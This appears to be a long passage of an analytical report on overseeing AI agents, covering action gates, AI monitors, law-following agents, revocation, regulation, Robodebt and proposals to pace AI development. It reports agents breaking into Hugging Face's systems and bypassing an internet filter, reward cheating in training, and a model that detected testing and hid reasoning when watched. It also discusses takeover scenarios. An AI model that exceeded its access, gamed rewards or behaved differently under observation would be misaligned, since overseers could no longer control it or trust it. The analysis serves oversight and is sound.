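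### Fixed rules and AI monitors

A fixed rule always produces the same output for the same input. An auditor can therefore rerun a decision months later and get the same result, and an attacker cannot use persuasion to get an exception. But the rule covers only what its author thought of. Blycha and colleagues discuss an AI agent that runs an online business under two fixed rules, a maximum transaction value and a list of approved trading partners. The agent could obey both rules and still mislead customers about prices.

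An AI monitor could read the agent's messages and judge whether they are misleading, even if nobody foresaw the trick. But it might judge the same message differently on another day, and an attacker could try to manipulate it through the text it reads. The monitor can also miss harmful actions and flag harmless ones, so a firm needs to measure its error rates before relying on it.

Designers disagree about how much to trust such monitors. *Deontic Policies* keeps language models out of the decision. It criticises systems that turn a written policy into prompts for an AI judge, because they bring back the unpredictability that the gate was meant to remove. *Runtime Governance* allows an AI judge but treats its answer as one more step in the agent's path, and a fixed rule then takes that answer into account. An auditor could reproduce what the rule did with the answer, but not necessarily the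 answer itself.

Blycha and colleagues let the two kinds of check limit each other. If a message satisfies the fixed rule but the AI monitor finds it misleading, a person reviews the message before the agent can send it. A separate component that learns from a manager's past decisions can tighten the agent's limits, but only the manager can loosen them. This is a sensible way to use a fallible monitor, because the fixed rules still apply if the monitor is too lenient, and a monitor that is too strict mainly creates extra work for the person who handles the escalated cases.

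Fixed rules can also depend on AI. The leak rule in the email example works only if somebody has labelled the customer file 8. A large firm has too many files to label by hand, so it would probably use an AI classifier. If the classifier labels a confidential file 1, the rule will always let it out.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

A gate enforces rules from outside the agent. In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and colleagues (2025) want developers to build respect for the law into the agent itself. Such an agent would be loyal to the person or organisation it works for only within the law, so it would refuse an order to commit a crime. They focus on high-stakes settings, especially government, and on core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

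Their concern is partly about power. An official who wants to break the law usually needs help from other people, and some of them will refuse or report it. A government that replaced those people with obedient AI agents would remove this check. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents that would break the law for whoever controls them "AI henchmen".

Earlier legal scholars mostly imagined that programmers would translate a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary, since language models can read laws in ordinary language and reason about how they apply. They also propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents. An agent could have these duties without having the rights of a person.

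The advantage of this approach is that the agent follows the law even where nobody has installed a gate, and it can apply vague standards that are hard to write as fixed rules. But the safeguard depends on the same model whose behaviour is in doubt. If training fails to make the model law-abiding, or if somebody removes that training, nothing else in the proposal stops an illegal action as it happens. That is a good reason to use law-following agents alongside a gate rather than in place of one.

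A law-following agent should clearly refuse to break into another company's servers. But the Hugging Face attack began in a test of how well models could hack, and developers who switch off safeguards for such tests, as OpenAI did, would probably want to switch off law-following too.

Lawmakers and developers would also have to decide which laws the agent must follow and how sure it must be that an act is illegal before it refuses. An agent that refused whenever the law was uncertain would be little help to a lawyer or a tax adviser.

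### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, the register and automated legal check that Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026, builds legal rules into the software around the agent. Unlike the gates above, it is meant to work between companies as well as within one. For example, a manufacturer might want an agent to order parts from suppliers.

The manufacturer first registers the agent. The registry should be independent of both AI developers and the companies that use their systems. The public can look up the agent, but the registrar discloses the name of the person responsible for it only as the law provides. A cryptographic code ties the entry to the particular AI system, so another system cannot simply act under its name.

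Lawyers then write what the paper calls smart legal instruments. These are contracts or company policies in ordinary legal language, paired with clauses that software can evaluate. For example, an instrument might allow the agent to order parts from approved suppliers up to a certain value. If an instrument refers to legislation, the software applies the version in force at the time of each action.

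When the agent proposes an order, software attached to the agent checks the order against these instruments. The software then allows the order, denies it, escalates it to the responsible person, or forwards it to a central system if the decision depends on information the local software lacks. The agent also carries a signed credential, which the supplier's software can check before accepting the order.

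For some acts, the instrument can require separate approval from two parties. Blycha and colleagues compare this to a bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. A commander and the ruler each held half, and the halves had to match before the commander could mobilise fifty or more armoured troops, except in an emergency. Requiring two approvals protects against a single compromised agent or careless manager, but approval takes longer.

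The people responsible for the agent make most of their decisions when they write or approve the instruments. They also decide the escalated cases, but according to the paper, a person who receives too many may start approving them without thinking. The instrument can therefore set a limit on escalations. If the agent exceeds it, the system narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver. Narrowing the agent's scope seems better because it reduces the number of doubtful cases, while a second approver adds work.

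### Revoking an agent's authority

Switching off an agent is more complicated when it has given tasks to other agents or made deals with other companies. Aurite's gate and the Autonomy Under Law Architecture both work without the agent's cooperation. The gate checks its off switch at every request, so a switched-off agent cannot get permission for its next action. The architecture goes further by cancelling the agent's credential and every credential derived from it. If the ordering agent has created five helpers, they lose their authority at the same time. The architecture also notifies the suppliers' software, which then refuses new orders.

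Revocation can be partial. If stopping the agent would halt a factory, the manufacturer can instead reduce the agent's authority, for example to small orders from existing suppliers. The parties can agree on such steps and on notice periods before anything goes wrong.

Under common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorised may remain bound by the agent's deals with anyone who did not know its authority had ended. A supplier who had not heard of the revocation might therefore still be able to enforce an order. The architecture shortens the delay between revocation and notice by sending notice at machine speed, and it records when the notice arrived. Whether a registry entry counts as notice to companies outside the system depends on legislation, so even this highly automated form of oversight needs a legislature to act and is again exposed to the lawmaking gap.

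Revocation also cannot stop an agent that does not need permission. Suppliers that use the system would refuse to deal with an unregistered copy of the ordering agent because it would have no valid credential, but the copy could keep running elsewhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into its systems, so cancelling a legal credential would not have removed them.

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge many of these weaknesses. They concede that badly drafted instruments can do more harm than they prevent. When two companies' software applies different versions of a contract, the system usually detects the mismatch only after an agent has acted. A contract between two companies does not settle what they owe to an outsider whom their agents harm. An approver can still click "yes" without reading, although the record will show who did it. The paper also does not fully explain how an attacker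 might defeat the system, for instance if two companies colluded or the operator of the central system was dishonest. Because the system mostly affects registered agents, its benefits depend on how many companies join.

### What has been built and tested

The designs differ greatly in how far they have got.

| Design | What exists | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| *Deontic Policies* | A prototype on one machine, with simulated credential checks and a log that is not tamper-evident | Under 10 milliseconds per decision |
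| Oswal and Cadeddu | A gate, identity system and ledger in a few private pilots; discovery is partly built, and supply-chain checks are not connected to the gate | No measured outcomes |
| *Runtime Governance* | A mathematical framework, and a gate under development at Kyvvu | None |
| Blycha and colleagues | A version running in simulations on a supercomputer | None published |
| Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi | A design on paper | None; the 100-millisecond response time is a target |
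| *Law-Following AI* | A legal proposal | None |

The prototype's time of 10 milliseconds supports the claim that a gate with fixed rules can keep up with an agent. Passing messages between programs took most of that time, and evaluating the rules took less than a millisecond. But the measurement is preliminary and comes from a system with example policies. None of these works reports how many harmful actions a gate stopped in practice or how many harmless ones it blocked. A firm would need to know both before trusting a gate with customer records.

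The pilots have at least shown how such a system can fail unnoticed. Oswal and Cadeddu report that a component meant to verify records verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. Its status was based on the absence of errors, and a disconnected component produces none. A firm can guard against this by regularly sending the gate an action it should block and having a person check that the gate blocks it.

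## The argument that law and human review remain the main levers

The designs for machine-speed oversight include nothing that forces a company to install an action gate or keep it running. People who want to rely mainly on law and human review start from this weakness, arguing that only law can make a company keep a control it would rather drop. They also argue that the decisions law governs are slow enough for people to make, that somebody must answer for harm, and that people have a right to reasons and an appeal when a decision affects them.

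### Only law can compel

OpenAI decided for itself which safeguards to switch off for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and Hugging Face had no say. A company has stronger commercial reasons to stop an agent that wastes its own money than one that harms outsiders, so legal requirements matter most for preventing harm to outsiders.

Public authorities have powers that voluntary standards cannot provide. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU's AI Act lets authorities inspect a company's premises without notice, demand its documentation and sometimes its source code, and impose fines. They can also have an AI system withdrawn from the market.

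Some AI executives would prefer the industry to supervise itself. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate one another. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, reply that FINRA works only because it is built on nearly a century of securities law. It enforces statutes as well as industry standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it. The United States has no comparable law or agency for AI.

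Ramzanali and Lenhart also describe a draft bill that Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers and that later leaked. The bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, and let AI companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it. Ramzanali and Lenhart see this as a sign that even a company with a reputation for caution lobbies for rules that suit it.

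In April, Anthropic chose to release Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to only a handful of organisations. Persuasion's *We Need An AI Regulator* quotes US Senator Mark Warner telling a Senate committee that he was thankful the developer was Anthropic, because voluntary testing would not protect the public from a less ethical chief executive.

Advocates of machine-speed oversight can accept all this and still object that a law requiring a control is only as effective as the control itself. Even if a law required a gate on outgoing customer data, somebody would have to check that the gate worked. The failure of Aurite's verification component showed that a company could, in good faith, certify a gate that was doing nothing.

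### The case for an expert agency

Programmers build up "technical debt" when they take shortcuts to release software on time that make every later change harder. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that American technology policy has built up "regulatory debt" in the same way, because the government keeps stretching laws written for other purposes and industries.

Privacy law is their main example. In 1973, a government advisory committee recommended that people should have the right to see and correct records about themselves. The next year, Congress applied the committee's principles to federal agencies but not to companies, which it then regulated one sector or scandal at a time. For instance, it passed the Video Privacy Protection Act in 1988 after a reporter discovered which videos a Supreme Court nominee had rented. AI developers now train models on data gathered under this patchwork of laws.

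The federal government has improvised with AI too. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales to foreign countries, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. After informal negotiations, officials lifted the restriction within weeks. The episode shows that a government can act quickly against a frontier model without a new statute. But when officials settle the terms in private, other developers can hardly tell what would trigger the next order. According to Persuasion's article, nobody knows who in the administration has final authority over such orders.

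Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an agency with deep technical and legal expertise. It would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect data. They favor this broad remit because AI companies depend on cloud services, search engines and app stores that Congress never properly regulated, and rules covering only a few frontier developers would not reach those markets.

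A wide remit would also overlap with the authority of existing agencies. AI Now Institute's *I. Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* notes that agencies already have authority over particular uses of AI, as the Food and Drug Administration does over medical devices. Congress would have to decide which agency oversees an AI agent that both schedules a hospital's patients and pays its bills.

Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, favours a commission of about five members, independent of the president so that politics has less influence on its decisions. He doubts that Congress can still create one, because the Supreme Court has recently rejected the idea of independent agencies, except for the Federal Reserve and possibly a few others. A president could publicly promise not to dismiss commissioners without cause, but nobody could enforce the promise.

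Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, points out that any bill must also survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes this as a chance to pass narrower rules. For people who want an agency, the prospect of a veto means the lawmaking gap will probably stay open for some time.

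A new agency may lack the staff to do its job. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had 125 employees in late 2025, including lawyers, economists and people working on other tasks, such as AI for social good. METR had 30 people for the much narrower job of evaluating what frontier models can do as agents. The AI Office pays senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000, while METR offers between $200,000 and $340,000 for technical roles. Governments could raise pay, so the gap is not an argument against having an agency, but an underfunded one would struggle to judge whether a company's gate works.

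### Decisions that leave time for people

Much of AI law could work like the licensing of lorry drivers. A licensing office may take weeks to decide whether somebody can drive a lorry, and nobody expects it to act in the second before a crash. Similarly, the law can settle who may deploy an AI system, what tests must come first and what liability applies, and none of these decisions has to keep pace with the agent's individual actions.

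During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations within days of finding an intruder in an internal service. If a law had required an outside expert to approve the restart, the expert could have spent days reviewing it.

The National Law Review article suggests that regulators write rules that last by naming the conduct they want to prevent, such as an AI system escaping its permitted environment or misleading the people who oversee it. Each company would choose its own methods of preventing that conduct and show that they work. Companies could also require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor.

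Article 14 of the AI Act regulates an earlier decision, how a provider designs a high-risk system before selling it. The provider must design the system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
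- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Suppose a bank uses a high-risk AI system to assess loan applications. The employee who oversees it must be able to learn, for example, that it assesses self-employed applicants inaccurately, and to grant a loan that the system recommended refusing. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output, so a human on the loop can be enough. These duties will not apply before December 2027.

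Gardhouse and colleagues' doubts about kill switches and rollbacks apply directly to the last two items on the list. A rollback cannot undo an email that the recipient has already read. A kill switch that stops an agent halfway through moving a database may leave neither copy usable.

Many agents also fall outside Article 14. It covers systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, mostly because of their intended use, such as hiring or assessing credit. A general office assistant with access to a company's email and bank account may not qualify, though it could do more damage than a hiring tool. Providers usually classify their own systems. In one study of 106 uses of AI, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent.

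Responsibility is also divided among companies. One may develop the model, another build the agent, a third use it, and a fourth supply its tools. The Act largely leaves out the toolmaker. It also relies heavily on information that companies provide before a system goes on sale, but an agent's risks change whenever it gets a new tool.

Gardhouse and colleagues still want AI law. They conclude that the Act covers agents in principle but fits them poorly in practice, and that regulators need more expertise and need to be able to see what agents are doing over time. Redrafting the rules would not be enough. Their conclusions support some automated monitoring but give no reason to leave it to companies.

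Advocates of machine-speed oversight have a good reply to the argument about slow decisions, which is that the danger may arise after the decision. An agent that was harmless when a regulator approved it can become dangerous when it gains access to customer records. But a person usually grants that access, and a law can require a new assessment then. The reply is much stronger when agents gain access without permission, as OpenAI's did. It would be stronger still if AI systems took over building their successors, because humans would then no longer make the slow decisions about the next model.

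### Somebody has to answer for harm

An AI agent cannot pay damages, lose a professional licence or go to prison. If a company could escape liability by blaming its agent, anyone the agent harmed would have nobody to sue.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate him.

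A company might instead argue that nobody could have predicted what its agent would do. Blycha and colleagues think this defence is weak in common law. Courts ask whether the company could have foreseen the kind of harm, and generally do not require it to have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. Published incidents have made it well known that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk a company takes on when it uses one.

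The National Law Review article also proposes that each company make a particular senior employee responsible for a highly autonomous system. That person would understand the system well enough to know when to intervene and have the authority to pause it. Financial firms already name supervisors for their automated systems. A named supervisor has a personal reason to ask questions before something goes wrong, while a committee may not.

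The main reply is that accountability after the event does not prevent irreversible harm. A court can order a company to compensate the people whose medical records its agent leaked, but it cannot make the records secret again. If agents damaged a power grid, the compensation could exceed the company's assets.

The threat of liability has more effect before any harm occurs than this reply suggests. Suppose a leak would cost a company €10 million, and a gate would reduce the yearly chance of one from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The gate is then worth up to €400,000 a year to the company if it has to pay for the harm, and almost nothing if it does not. A liability rule can give a company a reason to buy the control that machine-speed advocates recommend.

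Deterrence only works if somebody can trace the harm to the company responsible and that company can pay. Both are doubtful when agents from several companies interact. Blycha and colleagues argue that courts are slow to decide who is responsible, and that existing legal processes will often fail to find the evidence. They also warn that strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was not at fault, could discourage companies from using agents at all unless there are better ways to trace responsibility and insure against the risk. A tamper-evident ledger would help with the evidence. But a company that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it anyway has little reason to care how large the damages are, so liability for catastrophic harm cannot replace a control that works in advance.

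### Reasons, appeals and token reviews

If a bank refuses somebody a loan, the applicant may want to know why, even if the refusal is lawful. Without reasons, the applicant cannot tell whether the bank made a mistake, and knowing about a mistake is not much use unless the applicant can appeal to somebody who can change the decision.

As adopted in 2016, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A typical example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law with suitable safeguards permits it. When the company relies on a contract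 or consent, it must let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Under guidance from EU data protection authorities, a bank's refusals still count as "solely" automated if it pays an employee just to click "approve" on every one. For the review to count, the reviewer must consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

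The EU's highest court took a similar approach in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that an automatically calculated credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A lender cannot avoid Article 22 just because an employee formally signs the refusal.

These rules assume that a competent reviewer with enough authority will catch mistakes, but whether that happens is a separate empirical question. They also cover only decisions about individual people, so Article 22 does not apply when an agent deletes a company's backups, even though the harm is serious.

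The AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the role certain high-risk systems played in a decision. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that people cannot sue under the Act itself and must instead complain to a public authority or rely on other EU law. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on the same thinly staffed regulators.

Human judgment also matters because many legal standards are deliberately vague. If a landlord must make repairs within a "reasonable" time, two days may be too long for broken heating in January, while three weeks may be fine for a cupboard door. A programmer could write a separate deadline for each repair, but cases the list does not cover would soon arise, such as a tenant with a newborn baby or a landlord who cannot get a spare part. A judge can consider such facts when they arise and explain why they matter.

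Language models weaken this objection because they can apply words like "reasonable" without a complete list of cases. An automated system can also give better reasons than some officials. A gate's ledger can identify the exact rule that stopped a payment, while a tired official may forget why they refused an application.

However, identifying a rule does not justify it, and a language model's assessment of what is reasonable does not settle a dispute. People accept a judge's decision, even if they dislike it, partly because the judge has public authority, hears both sides and is subject to appeal. A model chosen and configured by the landlord's company has no such authority over the tenant. Automated checks can be useful for first decisions, but the tenant still needs an independent body to appeal to.

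### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known test of what happens when a government lets software enforce the law. Its software applied a fixed rule to a very large number of people and used no AI agent or language model.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains how the government used the system between July 2015 and November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare:

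1. The system took a person's earnings from tax records.
2. It spread those earnings evenly over the fortnights in the period under review.
3. It compared this average with the income that the person had reported for each fortnight to Centrelink, the welfare agency.
4. If the comparison suggested that Centrelink had paid too much, the government sought to recover the difference.

The averaging rule works for someone with a steady wage. Suppose instead that a student, Mia, earns A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights while claiming no benefit. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights of the year and receives a benefit of A$560 a fortnight. To keep the example simple, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

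Mia reports everything truthfully and owes nothing. But the system divides her yearly earnings of A$20,800 by 26 to get A$800 a fortnight. With that income, her benefit would have been A$350 lower. The system therefore calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by A$350 in each of the 13 fortnights when she didn't work, and she receives a demand for A$4,550.

Mistakes of this kind were easy to predict. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation, explains that averaging works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Its author wrote an expert report on the subject for the later public inquiry.

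The scheme also made the errors hard to correct. According to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, the letters did not explain the basis of the debts, so people could not tell whether theirs was wrong. In LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, Joel Townsend, the director of Monash Law Clinics, says the scheme shifted the burden of proof from Centrelink to the people receiving welfare. Mia would have had to find old payslips to disprove the claim against her.

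The Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each. The government recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. Some counts of the victims are higher. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's statement on the inquiry, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, mentions more than 500,000.

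The government promised to refund the money and withdraw the debts, and agreed to pay a further A$112 million. In June 2026, a judge approved another settlement of A$548.5 million. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what the scheme unlawfully recovered.

### Automation, the rule or the missing checks

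The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". This description does not specify which part of the scheme caused the harm.

The most direct answer is that the rule was at fault. The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on averaging alone. If officials had done the same calculation by hand, Mia's debt would still have been A$4,550 and still unlawful. If the software had used her actual income for each fortnight, it would have found no debt. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT University's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, argues that the machine did not fail, because people had given it a task beyond its abilities.

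But the rule alone does not explain the scale of the harm. Until the system was automated, a Centrelink officer made basic enquiries before deciding whether to send a letter, and there were about 20,000 interventions a year, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Government to Pay $1.8 Billion Over Illegal Robodebt Extortion Scheme*. The 433,000 people in the court's figures work out at about 100,000 a year. The comparison is rough because the two numbers count slightly different things and the first comes from a law firm's website. Still, an officer would have found the error in Mia's case with one phone call to ask her employer when she had worked.

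The Royal Commission concluded that Robodebt's automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The system also could not depart from its programmed steps, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

The unlawful rule created the false debts, and automation without human checks turned them into a national scandal. Restoring the checks would have helped only if officers had the power to reject the average. An officer ordered to apply it would have been a token reviewer, which is not enough under the GDPR guidance.

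People higher up had the power to stop the scheme, but they let it run for more than four years. The Federal Court said that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, though it saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals rejected averaged debts in individual cases. Those rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the government kept using averaging for everyone else. A Federal Court case in 2019, which AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) describes, finally established that such debt notices were invalid.

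Advocates of machine-speed oversight can fairly say that the legal remedy came too late. Refunds did not undo the harm to people who had fallen into hardship, and some families told the court that relatives had killed themselves. Blycha and colleagues cite Robodebt as a case of automated decisions without adequate legal control. Their architecture would check each action against the legislation in force.

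Such a check would have stopped the letters only if the people who wrote it had interpreted the legislation correctly, and the government's interpretation was the problem. A check that enforced the averaging rule would have approved every letter. Faster oversight would not have helped much either, because officials had years to notice the errors, and Mia's debt would have been just as wrong a month after the system sent the letter.

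The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made recommendations that fit this diagnosis. It recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek a review, and that departments publish a plain explanation of how the process works and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. Such experts could have spotted the flaw in averaging before the first letter went out. The Commission also recommended that a public body have the power to audit automated decisions, and that the welfare agency bring important tribunal rulings to the attention of senior officials. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted the recommendations at least in principle, but promised only to consider a legal framework and an audit body.

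## Slowing AI down so that people can keep up

A third answer is to slow the AI down instead of speeding up the oversight. Developers can slow development by pausing training or by staged release, in which a few users get a new model before everyone else. Companies that use AI agents can slow their operation, for instance by capping an agent's actions per hour or by delaying some actions.

Slower development gives legislators and evaluators more time, so it narrows the lawmaking and testing gaps. Slower operation narrows the review gap.

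People could keep using the AI they already have if development slowed. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that even if developers built nothing more powerful, today's chatbots would keep working and businesses could keep finding uses for them.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. OpenAI argued the same week that no single company should decide the pace and that democratic governments should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

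The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed it. They urged the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary.

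The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives the main reason to develop a way to slow AI down before companies and governments need it. If they wait, they may be unable to coordinate, or may have to use much worse methods.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was time to slow AI down (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had started to help build its successors, so its progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The other was the Hugging Face attack, which had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

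Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, and researchers had little dangerous behaviour to study. Researchers now have plenty to study, and he believes "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers use the time for alignment, which means getting models to pursue what people intend.

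Gaining a year or two would require a large slowdown. If models would otherwise reach the critical level in two years, developers would have to work at two-thirds of their present pace to delay this to three years, and at half their present pace to delay it to four.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. He does not want to halt training. His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this step alone. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and governments would negotiate with authoritarian states. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the agreement between companies would need an antitrust exemption from the US government. Amodei also suggests an international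 speed limit on self-improving AI, which he compares to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and considers barely possible.

### Christiano's case for braking early

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, made a more urgent case for slowing down in November 2026 in the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management they would need to slow down later, when it matters most. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. Christiano and Wiblin published the lectures with a summary of his advice. The third lecture covers what slowing down would involve, along with transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination.

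Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's proposal as a pause in frontier algorithmic progress (better methods for building the most advanced models) until security and alignment are ready.

Christiano favors starting early because a late pause could fail. If a company builds a very powerful model and delays its release for safety, but its security is weak, somebody may steal the model or the methods behind it. The delay would then hold back only the careful company. He also doubts that companies' risk assessments would reveal trouble in time. A plan to stop once danger appears depends on both strong security and timely risk assessments.

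He sees "really no evidence" that progress will slow by itself in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build as fast as they can, though he stresses that any such number is subjective. His argument about theft does not depend on that estimate, since a stolen model would defeat a pause even if the risk of takeover were much lower.

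### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped some of their work in 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI had also found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Rodriguez reports that the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. OpenAI says the run restarted on 28 August.

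The pause gave OpenAI time to improve its security, but the company began releasing Astra in September even though the model's testers said they could not tell whether it was safe. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that somebody was reading.

Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. On 31 August, it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to earn a reward, and the model may learn to earn it by cheating. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies saw these environments as a source of their agents' bad behaviour.

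In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause of training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites, while OpenAI's own report cited an agent that had bypassed an internet filter on 20 September. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. By 19 November it had released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Zvi. The pause had therefore probably ended within eight weeks, though the releases do not show when training resumed or what had changed.

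Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January, this time without an incident prompting it. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic did this "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He said the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models.

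These cases show that developers can stop valuable work at short notice. They are much weaker evidence that a developer would stop for long while a rival carried on. The pauses lasted weeks, and it would take nearly nine six-week delays to add up to one of Amodei's extra years. Anthropic was also in a strong position when it delayed pretraining, because its newest model scored three points above GPT-6.2 Astra on one leading index.

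### A waiting period before AI builds better AI

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" but wants legislation to include speed limits on self-improvement. He recommends requiring a company to wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait, which exempts research on alignment, security and safety.

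A waiting period delays research by less than its own length, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make them 1.5 times as fast. In a 14-day wait, they do work that would have taken about 9 days with the new model, so they lose about 5 days. In a 90-day wait, they would lose 30. But if the new model made them ten times as fast, they would lose nearly 13 days in a 14-day wait. The rule therefore slows research slightly when progress is ordinary and more when AI starts to speed up its own development, which is the situation Amodei worries about.

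The exemption for safety work is hard to enforce. For example, a study of why a model cheats at its tasks could make the next model both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work.

Any broader limit on the pace of AI also needs a way to measure it. OpenAI has proposed using the perplexity of its models after pretraining, according to Zvi, in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

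perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each word that came next. If the model always gives that word a probability of 1 in 20, its perplexity is 20. Better models have lower perplexity, so a regulator could in principle limit how far perplexity may fall in a year. However, reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining, so a developer could stay within the limit and still train a model that is much better at hacking.

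### Holding an agent's largest transfers

Companies can slow an AI agent down without waiting for a treaty or a law. For example, a bank whose agent makes 600 transfers an hour could hold the largest 2 per cent for 30 minutes so that an employee can check them.

- Number held: 600 × 0.02 = 12 transfers an hour. The other 588 go out immediately.
- Reviewing time: at three minutes each, the 12 transfers take 36 minutes, so one employee can check them. Checking all 600 would take 30 employees.
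- Delay: each held transfer waits 30 minutes. Averaged over all 600, that is 36 seconds per transfer.

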